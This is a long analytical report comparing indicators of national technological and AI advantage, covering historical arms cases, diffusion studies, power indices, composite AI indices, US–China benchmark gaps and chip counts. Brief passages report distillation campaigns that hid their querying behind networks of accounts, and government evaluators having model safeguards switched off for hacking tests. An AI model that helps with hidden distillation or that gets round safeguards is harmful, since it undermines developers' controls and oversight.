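Nuclear weapons are close to the first type. They needed enormous spending, but a government could build them in a separate programme and hand them to a few special units. Stalin gave the project first claim on money, scientists and prison labour, and did not have to reform the rest of the Soviet army. That explains why the American monopoly lasted only four years better than any weakness in American research does.

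Aircraft carriers are the third type. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but its navy mostly used carriers to support battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use them as the main striking force, and led in carrier warfare by the Second World War. The Soviet Union could match American missiles but never built a comparable carrier fleet, though it also had less need of one.

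Even a simple weapon can take decades to spread through an army. Prussia ordered its first needle guns, rifles that a soldier could load from the rear while lying down, in 1840, and took 26 years to re-equip its infantry. In 1866 Prussian troops with the new rifle defeated Austrians who still loaded from the muzzle and fired several times more slowly, though the Austrians had known about the gun for years. France adopted a better rifle within months, and its infantry carried it against Prussia in 1870. Prussia still won, largely through better artillery and faster mobilisation. A forecaster could not have told from the date of the invention or the first order when Prussia would benefit, and one comparing rifles in 1870 would have expected France to win.

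### Forecasting productivity and forecasting arms

The indicators that successfully predicted productivity all concerned the ordinary use of technology: growth in total factor productivity, the number of computers in civilian work, and the average level of technology across many industries. That average is more reliable than the level of any one technology, as continuous casting shows. Research spending and the number of scientists gave the wrong prediction.

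Those two measures correctly suggested that the Soviet Union would keep up in arms. They were most useful alongside military budgets and the capacity to build weapons in quantity. The date of a first test was a weaker guide, since the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile but was far behind in missiles five years later. Military indicators are also harder to observe. The CIA's *Analysis of Soviet Science and Technology* describes how ordinary spying and reconnaissance could not get near enough to Soviet test sites, so the agency had to invent new ways of collecting information.

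The two kinds of forecast may agree over a long enough period, because weapons came to depend on computers. The evidence is mixed. A 1985 Pentagon comparison of 20 basic technologies, which survives as a chart in CIA files, showed the United States pulling further ahead in only one. Wherever else the balance was changing, it was moving towards equality. The Pentagon warned that the chart did not compare weapons in service. But Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the Soviet General Staff, told the American journalist Leslie Gelb in 1983 that his country could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. He said that even the Defence Ministry did not have computers in every office. Gelb published the remarks in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

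## Statistical tests across many countries, and composite AI indices

Each historical case is a single contest, so an indicator can match the outcome by luck. Studies of many countries, counties or wars can show whether an indicator does better than chance. But most of them test something a little different from strategic advantage, such as why some countries are poor or some American counties are rich.

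### Two centuries of technology in 139 countries

The broadest evidence on diffusion comes from *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017), which followed 25 major technologies of the past 200 years across 139 countries. When the use of a technology such as telephone lines is plotted over time, relative to the size of each economy, most countries follow roughly the same curve. The paper measures a country's adoption lag by how late its curve starts, and its intensity of use by how low the curve runs. Because rich countries buy more of everything, the method assumes that doubling a country's income doubles its demand for each technology, and treats only the remaining differences as differences in intensity.

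The average adoption lag was 42 years, and countries outside the West used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western ones. The lag between rich and poor countries has shrunk over time, but the gap in intensity of use is wider for recent inventions than for those of 200 years ago.

In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and in 2000 it was 7.2 times. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced 75% of this widening, compared with 80% in an earlier version of the paper. Late arrival explains a good part of the divergence in the nineteenth century, and low intensity explains the divergence in the twentieth. In *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Comin and Mestieri used 15 technologies and 166 countries and found that differences in intensity accounted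 for 44% of the differences in income per head. The figure was 52% when they estimated how demand rises with income instead of assuming it.

If AI follows the same pattern, surveys will soon show similar shares of firms using it at all in many countries, and most of the difference in income will come from how much they use it.

The study has a large gap as evidence about great powers, though, because its 17-member Western group includes Britain, Germany, the United States and Japan. The American overtaking of Britain and Japan's failure to overtake the United States both happened within that group, so a comparison between groups does not cover them. The factors that distinguish France from Malawi may not explain how it differs from Germany.

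The study also explains past outcomes and doesn't forecast, because Comin and Mestieri estimated intensity from long runs of data that nobody had when the technology was new. Low intensity may also be partly a symptom of wider economic problems. They say it could come from the cost of learning a particular technology or from the general inefficiency of an economy. A country with unreliable courts and frequent power cuts will use less of most technologies, and persuading its firms to buy more AI wouldn't necessarily fix those problems.

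### Engineers, patents and technical books

Comparing places within one country removes some of these problems, because they share a currency, a legal system and a market. *Engineering Growth* (Maloney and Valencia Caicedo, 2022) counts engineers in the labour force of American counties between 1870 and 1914, and in states and countries elsewhere in the Americas, and compares the counts with incomes today. One draft of the paper reports that one standard deviation more engineers in 1880 (a typical difference between counties) goes with incomes about 10% higher now, and that patenting adds another 10%. An earlier draft, from 2017, put the effect of engineers at 16%, so the estimate depends a good deal on the details of the analysis.

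Engineers may have moved to counties that already had good prospects. The study therefore controls for literacy and for the numbers of lawyers and physicians, who would also have been drawn to such counties. It also uses the land-grant programme of 1862, under which the federal government gave states land to pay for colleges teaching agriculture and engineering. The programme raised the number of engineers in some places for reasons that had little to do with a county's economic prospects. If those extra engineers are also associated with higher incomes, that strengthens the evidence that engineers helped raise incomes.

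This is the best statistical support for Ding's emphasis on ordinary engineers, and an observer in 1880 could have collected the data, unlike the intensity figures. It is weaker evidence about rivalry between states. Engineers and firms can move freely between counties, so a county may gain at its neighbour's expense, with no gain to the country. The 2017 draft found that some countries with similar incomes in 1900 differed tenfold in engineers, and that this helps explain why their incomes diverged over the next century.

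Patents did as well as engineers in this study, which suggests that measures of invention can be useful. Akcigit, Grigsby and Nicholas (2017), in *The Rise of American Ingenuity*, linked American patents to states and counties and matched inventors to the censuses from 1880 to 1940. They concluded that patented inventions caused long-run growth in the regions that produced them.

In *Read All About it!! What happens following a technology shock?* (2010), the University of Toronto economist Michelle Alexopoulos reached nearly the opposite conclusion about patents by asking instead whether an indicator can predict productivity a few years ahead. She counted the new technology books published in the United States each year from 1955 to 1997, reasoning that publishers want a manual in the shops as soon as a product goes on sale. Patents can come much earlier or lead to nothing. The inventor of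 the photocopier patented it in the 1930s, but nobody could buy one until 1950.

Alexopoulos then estimated two equations in which each year's productivity and book count depend on both figures for the year before, plus a trend. The equations show how much of the later change in productivity follows from unexpected changes in the number of books. At nine years, books on computers explained between 19% and 42%, depending on how she measured productivity and which computer books she counted. Patents explained less than 2.5%. Research spending predicted one measure of productivity well, but only several years out. She also ran the test with new history books, to check that she wasn't just measuring the health of the publishing industry, and found no relationship with productivity.

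Ding's argument for diffusion over innovation draws on findings of this kind, but Alexopoulos shows that her books do not track diffusion. The number of titles about the Commodore 64, a 1980s home computer, peaked well before its sales did, and the same was true of Windows 3.1. Her measure captures the moment when a technology becomes a product, after invention and before widespread use. None of the five AI measures captures that moment directly, although revenue probably comes closest.

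The results on patents are compatible because they cover different time horizons. Patents help predict which places will be rich over sixty or a hundred years, but they predict almost nothing about when productivity will rise over nine years. Alexopoulos's test covers only swings in American growth over 43 years, so it can't show whether a country with more technical books than its rival would pull ahead.

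### Software skills and computers

In his book, Ding tested the link between skills and diffusion across nineteen advanced and emerging economies from 1995 to 2020. Countries with more universities able to train software engineers to a reasonable standard also had more computers in use, even after he allowed for differences in income. He got similar results with other statistical methods and a larger set of countries.

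Of the studies here, this one bears most directly on great powers because it includes all the large economies. Ding counts universities that meet a threshold, so one outstanding department adds little to a country's total, as his theory requires.

But the test covers only one step of the theory, because its outcome is the spread of computers. Ding needs other evidence, mainly his historical cases, to show that this spread leads to faster growth and that faster growth leads to a change of leader. The Japanese case showed that computers explain only part of even a large gap in growth. Causation could also run the other way. A country with many computers has more jobs for programmers, and its universities will open departments to train people for them.

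### Wealth, weapons and who wins wars

Political scientists have tested national power against a harsher outcome, which is victory in war. Their usual measure is the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, maintained by the Correlates of War project, a long-running academic collection of data on conflict. It uses six components: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military personnel and military spending. A country's score is the average of its shares of the world total:

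CINC = (sum of the country's six world shares) ÷ 6

Countries score higher on the index if they are large and strong in nineteenth-century industries such as steel. China makes over half of the world's steel and has a very large population, so its score has been higher than the US score since the mid-1990s, when few people would have called China the stronger country. Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v6.0)* warns that data quality varies greatly between states and years.

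Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the trouble lies in counting gross resources. A populous country has to feed, police and defend its people, and what it spends on them it can't use against a rival. Nobody has good figures for these costs going back two centuries, so Beckley used a stand-in:

net power ≈ GDP × GDP per head = GDP² ÷ population

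If two countries have the same GDP but one has four times the population, the more populous country therefore gets a quarter of the other's score. This changes how Britain compares with China, which it defeated in both Opium Wars (1839–42 and 1856–60). On Maddison's figures for 1870, China's economy was nearly twice the size of Britain's ($190 billion against $100 billion, in 1990 dollars), but output per head was $530 in China and $3,190 in Britain. Britain had 35% of the two countries' combined GDP but 76% of their combined net power.

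Beckley found that his measure did better than GDP or the CINC at picking the winners of wars and lesser military disputes. *The Power of Nations Code*, by the pseudonymous blogger thirdwave, reruns a version of the test on Beckley's published data. It covers 141 attacker-target pairs, leaving out draws and states that joined a war later. For each measure, thirdwave calculated the attacker's share of the pair's combined power and checked how well that share explained who won.

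| Measure | Share of the variation in war outcomes explained |
|---|---|
| CINC | 7% |
| GDP | 12% |
| GDP × GDP per head | 26% |

The side with more net power won 107 of the 141 wars, or 76%. The attacker won 99 of them, or 70%, so someone who always picked the attacker would have been right nearly as often. Net power still adds information, because attackers with more of it than their targets won 83% of their wars, while attackers with less won 40%.

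The net power formula is a modest success, since it beats its rivals but still leaves three quarters of the variation unexplained. It also inherits the problems of GDP. Ding puts China's economy at around 65% of the American one at market exchange rates. China has roughly four times the population, so its net power is 0.65² ÷ 4, or about a tenth of the American level. Adjusted for lower prices in China, its economy is about 30% larger than the American one, and its net power is 1.3² ÷ 4, or about two fifths. The adjustment doubles China's relative GDP, and because the formula squares GDP, it quadruples China's relative net power. Both figures seem too low for a country with China's navy and factories, though the second is more plausible.

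Mark Souva, a political scientist at Florida State University, argues in *Material military power* (2023) that the common measures capture a country's potential and include its weapons only indirectly. He instead counts major naval, air and land weapons, along with nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles, for each country from 1865 to 2019. The Soviet Union shows how the two approaches can differ. The CIA estimated that Soviet output was 58% of the American level in 1975, and the Soviet population was almost a fifth larger, so Beckley's formula gives the Soviet Union less than a third of American net power. Yet by then it could match the United States in strategic missiles. A count of weapons would reflect this, but net power was a better guide to which state could sustain the competition.

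Souva's measure has the opposite weakness to Beckley's. It relies on weapons, which are so close to the outcome that they give little warning. A government that waited for a rival's AI lead to show up in the rival's weapons would learn about it very late.

Some researchers also forecast power itself. *Relative National Power Codebook* (Moyer, Markle and colleagues, 2024) documents three indices that feed into a model covering 188 countries through 2100. Such a forecast is useful only if the index predicts something else. If a country's score rises by 2060 because the model assumes GDP growth, the forecast of its power is just a forecast of its GDP.

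Beckley's formula, which needs only GDP and population, is most useful for AI as a baseline. An AI measure meant to predict strategic advantage should improve on it, but nobody seems to have checked whether any does.

### Four composite AI indices

Composite AI indices are built like the CINC, by putting several indicators on a common scale, weighting them and adding them up. Four of these indices are worth knowing in detail.

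Stanford HAI's Global AI Vibrancy Tool is the best-known composite index. Its 2024 release scored 36 countries on 42 indicators in eight groups: research, the economy, education, infrastructure, policy, responsible AI, diversity and public opinion. The indicators include notable models, private investment and the number of AI laws, and users can change the weights. The United States scored about 70, China 40 and Britain 27. In the next release, in late 2025, the United States had risen to about 79 and China had slipped to 37, although Chinese models had closed most of the gap in test scores in the meantime. The growing American lead in private investment probably explains some of this. The tool seems to describe the size and liveliness of a country's AI sector, which is different from showing which countries are catching up.

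The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index covers 174 economies. It averages scores for digital infrastructure, skills and labour-market policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics, but doesn't include AI models or chips. In the first release, which used 2023 data, Singapore, Denmark and the United States scored highest, between 0.77 and 0.80 out of 1. China scored about 0.64.

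Microsoft's estimates of AI use from about two years later allow a rough check of this index. They put Singapore near the top, as the index would suggest, but the United States and Denmark lower than their incomes would suggest, so the index did poorly, matching only one of the three countries. But the IMF wanted to know which countries could benefit from AI and cope with the disruption, and the number of people using chatbots is a crude test of that.

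The OECD.AI Index follows the advice to governments in the AI Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. The advice covers research, infrastructure, the policy environment, skills and international cooperation, so much of the index measures whether a government has done what the OECD recommends. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) compares the United States, China and France on indicators from the OECD, the IMF and the World Bank, and finds different profiles and trajectories. It also finds that the indicators barely cover some things that matter a great deal when a technology disappoints, such as whether a government can correct a bad decision or leave a supplier in practice. For example, a state may own a data centre and still be unable to change provider without rewriting its software and retraining its staff.

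Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* covers hardware most broadly. Rhodium, a research firm, divides the industry into eight layers: raw materials, energy, semiconductors, cloud infrastructure, models, communications networks, connected devices, and applications. It converts market shares into scores from 0 to 4, averages the scores of the products in each part of a layer, and then averages the parts. It compares China with a bloc that includes the G7, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan and several others, so the United States gets credit for Dutch and Taiwanese factories. Rhodium thinks this is right because American strength in AI chips depends on foreign manufacturers and suppliers.

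The simple averaging can give a minor component as much weight as one that a whole industry depends on. The scores are also based on market share, which was a poor guide to Japan's prospects in 1985. But Rhodium is more interested in vulnerability than in productivity, and today's market share in magnets is a fair measure of who could cut off whom next year.

None of the four publishers appears to have tested its index against later growth, trade or military strength. IMF economists have used preparedness scores in models of AI's effect on national income, but that assumes the scores matter. Rhodium uses a thought experiment about 2035 to look ahead. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) scores the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union, and states that it assesses what a policy provides on paper and does not estimate its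 results. It also leaves chips, GDP and talent out of the score so that a country doesn't get a better mark for its laws because it is rich.

An index's components can be more informative than its total. The 2020 Global Innovation Index ranked the United States third and China 14th overall, but when Ding split the index, he found the two countries close on innovation and far apart on diffusion.

Ding's split still depends on his judgement about which indicator belongs in which group, and average ranks ignore how far apart countries are. The index also scales many of its indicators by population or GDP, so China's score reflects its national average. This is appropriate for claims about productivity but misleading for claims about industrial or military scale, because the richest Chinese provinces have more people than most great powers ever had.

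### How the weights pick the winner

This example uses two invented countries that resemble the ones in most debates about AI. Country A leads in models and compute, and country B leads in adoption and manufacturing. Each gets a score out of 100 on each component.

| | Models | Compute | Adoption | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 100 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Country B | 85 | 15 | 60 | 100 |

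With equal weights, A scores 72.5 and B scores 65. Suppose another analyst thinks using AI matters more than inventing it, and gives adoption and manufacturing 40% each and models and compute 10% each. B then scores much higher than A. Both analysts could publish accurate tables from the same data.

| How the analyst combines the scores | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (25, 25, 25, 25) | 72.5 | 65 |
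| Slightly more for use (20, 20, 30, 30) | 67 | 68 |
| Much more for use (10, 10, 40, 40) | 56 | 74 |
| Equal weights, compute on a logarithmic scale | 72.5 | 76 |
| Equal weights, scores multiplied | 66.9 | 52.6 |

The second row is the most worrying because moving five points of weight from each of the first two components to the last two changes the leader, and hardly anybody could justify a weight of 25 rather than 20 with evidence.

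The fourth row keeps the weights but changes the scale for compute. B has 15% as much compute as A, so a proportional scale gives it 15. But each tenfold increase in compute may bring a similar improvement in models, and a logarithmic scale would then be more sensible. If a hundredth of the leader's compute scores 0 and equal compute scores 100, B gets 59 for compute and overtakes A overall. Indices usually describe this choice of scale in a technical appendix.

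In the last row the analyst multiplies the four scores and takes the fourth root, which nearly doubles A's lead. Adding the scores lets a country make up for a shortage of chips with plenty of factories, whereas multiplying them lets one very low score pull down the whole result. This is closer to Clancy and Naugle's view that the scarcest input limits growth.

Choosing which components to include also sets weights, because any component left out has a weight of zero. Rhodium widened its list to eight layers because it thought the usual focus on chips, cloud services and models overstates the United States' position. If the analyst drops manufacturing from the example and weights the other three components equally, A leads by 80 to 53.

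In principle, an analyst could set the weights from evidence by regressing later growth on the components, as in the test for whether a measure adds information beyond existing wealth, and using the estimated coefficients. The IMF's 174 economies would be plenty for predicting growth in general, though the outcomes would take ten years or more to arrive. There are too few contests between great powers to set weights for them this way. With four weights to choose and four or five past contests to explain, an analyst can nearly always find a set that picks every winner.

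## Benchmark results and the gap between leading models

Many comparisons of the United States and China use only each country's best model rather than a composite index. Stanford HAI put the American lead at 2.7% in March 2026. A month later, US government evaluators put it at about eight months. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from how each group measured the gap.

### What 39 Arena points mean

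In March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had an Arena rating of 1,503, and the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI calculated the gap as 2.7% by dividing the 39-point difference by the Chinese model's rating.

The percentage means very little, because the scale has no natural zero. Arena's formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so its operators could add 1,000 points to every model without changing any prediction. The American lead would then be 1.6%. If they subtracted 1,000 points, it would be 8.4%. The useful conversion is into votes:

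chance that the higher-rated model wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−difference ÷ 400))

With a 39-point lead, the American model would win about 56% of comparisons, leaving ties aside, because 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39 ÷ 400)) is about 0.56. In May 2023, according to Fortune (2026), GPT-4 had more than 1,300 points and the best Chinese model fewer than 1,000, so GPT-4 would have won at least 85% of the time. The five-point gap of February 2025 implies a win rate of about 51% for the leading model.

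Voters' preferences have converged, but a vote records only which answer a visitor liked, and style may decide it when both models can handle the question. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, which found that extra data from Arena improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. A high rating may therefore partly reflect training on Arena data.

### Scores on tests with right answers

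Other evaluators set tasks that a model either solves or doesn't. Their difficulty is combining tests of very different hardness, and several use item response theory, a method from school examinations. The simplest version gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty:

chance that a model solves a task = σ(ability − difficulty)

The function σ turns any number into a probability and gives 50% when ability equals difficulty. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. A model that scores 60% on a hard test can rank above one that scores 90% on an easy test.

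The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, uses this version. CAISI (2026) rated DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points on this scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

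The size of the gap depended heavily on the test.

| Test | Tasks | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (school mathematics) | Public | 100% | 97% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | Public | 96% | 90% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | Public | 81% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Not public | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Not public | 78% | 44% |
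| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | Public | 71% | 32% |

V4 Pro was about level with American models from two months earlier on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on the list that CAISI had fixed in advance, it was level with GPT-5, from eight months earlier.

One explanation is that developers train towards public tests, whose questions may also have appeared in the models' training data. But the hacking challenges are public too, and they produced the widest gap, so secrecy can't fully explain the pattern. The other explanation is saturation, when scores get so high that a test can no longer separate models. In a later CAISI evaluation, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, scored 98% on one mathematics competition and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95%. On PortBench, Mythos Preview scored 80% and GLM-5.2 scored 42%. A reader couldn't tell from the mathematics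 scores which model was stronger. Faulty questions make high scores even less informative, and a review that Stanford HAI cites found invalid-question rates of up to 42% in widely used tests.

The research company Artificial Analysis (2026) showed how much test privacy matters when it replaced several tests in its Intelligence Index in October. Private test sets or hidden answers now account for 60% of the index. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points on the old version. On the new one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, trailed by 12 (46 to 58). The new index also covers different subjects, so not all of the change is due to privacy. Kimi K3.1 Pro still beat every American model on one test of coding and computer tasks, Terminal-Bench 4.0.

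Nearly all these scores measure what a model can do at its best. On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its maximum effort setting, which cost about $10 a task, and 35 at low effort, which cost about $1. Small differences near the top of a scale can also matter a lot in use. If a job has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets 98% of steps right finishes about 67% of jobs, and one that gets 96% right finishes about 44%. A country whose models trail by two points on a saturated test could be far behind in the work that firms can hand over to them.

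### How far behind in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a score because the unit is the same for every test. The usual method is to find when a leading model first reached the score of the follower's newest model. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) did this on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's index and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2 was level with GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

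In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated in several ways how far Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026, lags behind the US frontier. Some of the scores are scaling01's own estimates from partial results.

| Method | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis's index, against the nearest American models | 1.5 months |
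| Artificial Analysis's index, between fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| Epoch AI's index, against the nearest American models | 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI's index, between fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Epoch AI's index, time for China to reach the level of Mythos Preview | 11 months |

The first four rows measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. The last row forecasts how long the follower will take to reach the leader's present position, and its figure is longer because scaling01 expects the Chinese trend to rise more slowly. An analyst could cite the first row to alarm Washington or the last to reassure it.

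Scaling01 prefers the Epoch figures because Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is, while Artificial Analysis sets its weights by hand. That seems right for general ability, though the hand-weighted index may be closer to everyday usefulness. Epoch's scores are still imprecise. The 90% interval for Kimi K3 runs from 153.9 to 158.2, which is almost four months of progress at the frontier's recent rate of 14 points a year.

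Most other estimates fall between four and nine months. Epoch AI's seven-month average covers lags of four to 14 months since 2023. In November 2026 Dan Wang, writing for the Hoover Institution, put the American lead at six to nine months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), estimated a gap of four to seven months on hacking alone in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind on hacking. The agreement is reassuring because CAISI is also tasked with helping to advance American leadership in AI and might be suspected of favouring American models.

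### What a lag means when models improve quickly

Eight months would be a trivial lead in shipbuilding. To see what it means in AI, it helps to use the time horizon, which is how long a person would need for the hardest tasks that a model completes half the time. Scaling01 puts the current doubling time of this measure, for software tasks, at about four months. The leader's advantage is then

ratio of time horizons = 2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

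If a Chinese model lags an American one by eight months and the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, the American model can complete tasks four times as long, such as a 20-hour programming task rather than a five-hour one. The ratio is 2.8 for a six-month lag and 4.8 for a nine-month lag. At the seven-month doubling time that METR estimated in early 2025, an eight-month lag would have meant a ratio of only about 2.2.

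The doubling time is uncertain, and evaluators may be losing the ability to estimate it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Some independent evidence suggests that a month of lag now means a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI reported in 2026 that the best open-weight models, most of which are Chinese, had trailed the frontier by an average of four months and 8 index points since January. Together, those figures imply that the frontier was advancing at about 24 points a year, well above its usual 14.

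A model that can complete tasks four times as long doesn't necessarily have four times the economic value. A firm whose longest programming task takes three hours gains little extra from a model that can handle 20-hour tasks. The ratio matters more when a single success on a very hard task is worth a lot, such as finding a way into a well-defended network.

### How long American leads have lasted

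Because releases are dated, we can check how long each American advance went unmatched by Chinese models. The first two rows compare scores on Epoch's index, and the others report government evaluators' findings. The last row uses UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which covers only hacking.

| American model | Chinese model that matched it | Time taken | Source |
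|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-mini, September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| OpenAI o1, December 2024 | Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 (hacking) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | 4 months | UK AISI |

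Some advances lasted longer than the table suggests. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, still scored about two points below OpenAI's o3, released that April. But no single American advance has kept its lead on Epoch's index for more than 14 months. The United States has stayed ahead by releasing new models, and every frontier model on the index since 2023 has been American. On Arena, however, American and Chinese models have swapped first place several times since early 2025.

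The American lead also belongs mostly to two companies. In October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places on Artificial Analysis's index. Google's best model scored 50, only four points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that Amazon took 177 days to match Anthropic's Fable 5 on a related index. Chinese companies usually take about as long, even though Amazon has no trouble buying chips. If one of the two leaders stumbled, the national gap could shrink quickly without China doing anything.

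### Unreleased models and copying

All these lags are measured from public releases, which may be the wrong starting point. Scaling01 says Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If the question is what Anthropic could do, a lag measured from the announcement is six weeks too short. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, but scaling01 thinks American companies test theirs for longer, which would add about another month to the true gap.

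Lennart Heim told Ostrovsky that the gap would be bigger without distillation, in which a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger one's answers or has the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Chan (2026), a China specialist at Brookings, told a US House committee that Anthropic had attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns that used networks of accounts to hide who was querying the models.

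Nobody knows how much distillation has helped Chinese models. Chan thinks that it can improve a model only so far and that Chinese developers have made real innovations, which American researchers recognise. Scaling01 looked for signs of distillation and found that the leading Chinese companies had improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about autumn 2025. Scaling01 doesn't put much weight on this finding, and the same pattern could appear because catching up is easier than leading or because the index rewards skills that are easy to train for.

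In July 2026, Kimi K3 passed the best American models on Arena's test of front-end coding, which means building the visible part of a website (Axios, *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*, 2026). A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found it significantly worse at hacking than the newest frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Its overall score was 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026).

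The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible reason for the gap. This is plausible, since a distilled model can learn only from the answers the original gives, and American companies block many requests for help with attacks. CAISI had to have some of these safeguards turned off to test American models at full strength. If distillation is the reason, the gap should be widest in the skills that developers withhold. But Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks three months after Kimi K3, so withholding answers may preserve the lead for a few months at most.

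### What a frontier lead has predicted

Benchmarks easily meet the first of the five conditions for calling a measure a predictor, early availability, but they do badly on another, resistance to inflation. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30. Scaling01 points out that the list had no tests of hacking or long documents and few of mathematics. Private tests are the best remedy available, although outsiders have to trust the tester.

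The frontier gap provides some information that national wealth doesn't, because model quality doesn't simply follow income. Germany and Japan are rich but have no model near the frontier. France has Mistral, whose Medium 3 scored 134.9 on Epoch's index in May 2025, slightly below o1-mini's score from eight months earlier. But the measure hardly separates countries outside the top few, and most states will never train a frontier model.

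A lead in model performance has been a good predictor of later leads. A forecast in 2023 that the best model a year later would be American would have been correct, as would the same forecast in every year since. But America's stock of chips and its investment would have supported the same forecast, so we can't tell from this record whether model scores were the useful indicator. Forecasts of the size of the gap have been less accurate, such as the 2023 prediction by Ding and his co-authors that China was years behind.

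The frontier gap has been a poor predictor of use. Chan reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, even though they trail on benchmarks. Free models attract developers who care about cost. The gap does better at predicting which companies earn more, but not how much more. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, while OpenAI's had passed an annual rate of $20 billion by the end of that year. A lag of about six months is too small to explain a ratio of nearly 200. OpenAI also has far more computing power and charges for nearly everything it makes.

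There is little reason to expect a gap of several months to bring a lasting lead in productivity, unless the lead compounds. Firms took a long time to reorganise around motors and computers. The case for a strategic advantage is stronger in cyber operations. UK AISI values the gap because it gives advance notice of when anyone will be able to download a capability without the developer's safeguards. Anthropic used its lead to give Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Four to seven months is enough to fix many flaws if the people responsible for the software act on the warning. It is also enough for a state to break into a rival's networks and leave itself a way back in, which could remain useful long after the rival has an equally good model.

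## Compute: counting chips, data centres and electricity

Rivals can learn from a leading model, or steal it, but they can't copy the chips it runs on. This is the main reason to think compute might predict lasting advantage better than model scores. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research group Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the real American advantage over China is a multiyear lead in compute, not a few months' lead in research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, told TIME that compute is arguably the biggest single driver of AI progress.

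Estimates of the American lead in compute range from about 5:1 to almost 50:1, mostly because analysts count different things.

### Turning chips into a common unit

Chip makers don't publish lists of their customers, so analysts work from sales. For Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, researchers start with the revenue that companies such as Nvidia and Broadcom report, fill the gaps with analysts' estimates and press reports, and work out how many chips of each kind reached buyers. They then convert the chips into H100-equivalents (H100e), named after an Nvidia processor that first shipped in 2022:

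H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak operations per second ÷ the H100's)

The operations are calculations on eight-bit numbers, a low precision that suits AI. Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Converting chip counts to H100 equivalents (H100e) greatly widens the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million, a ratio of about four to one. In H100e, the totals are 23 million and 880,000, a ratio of 26 to one.

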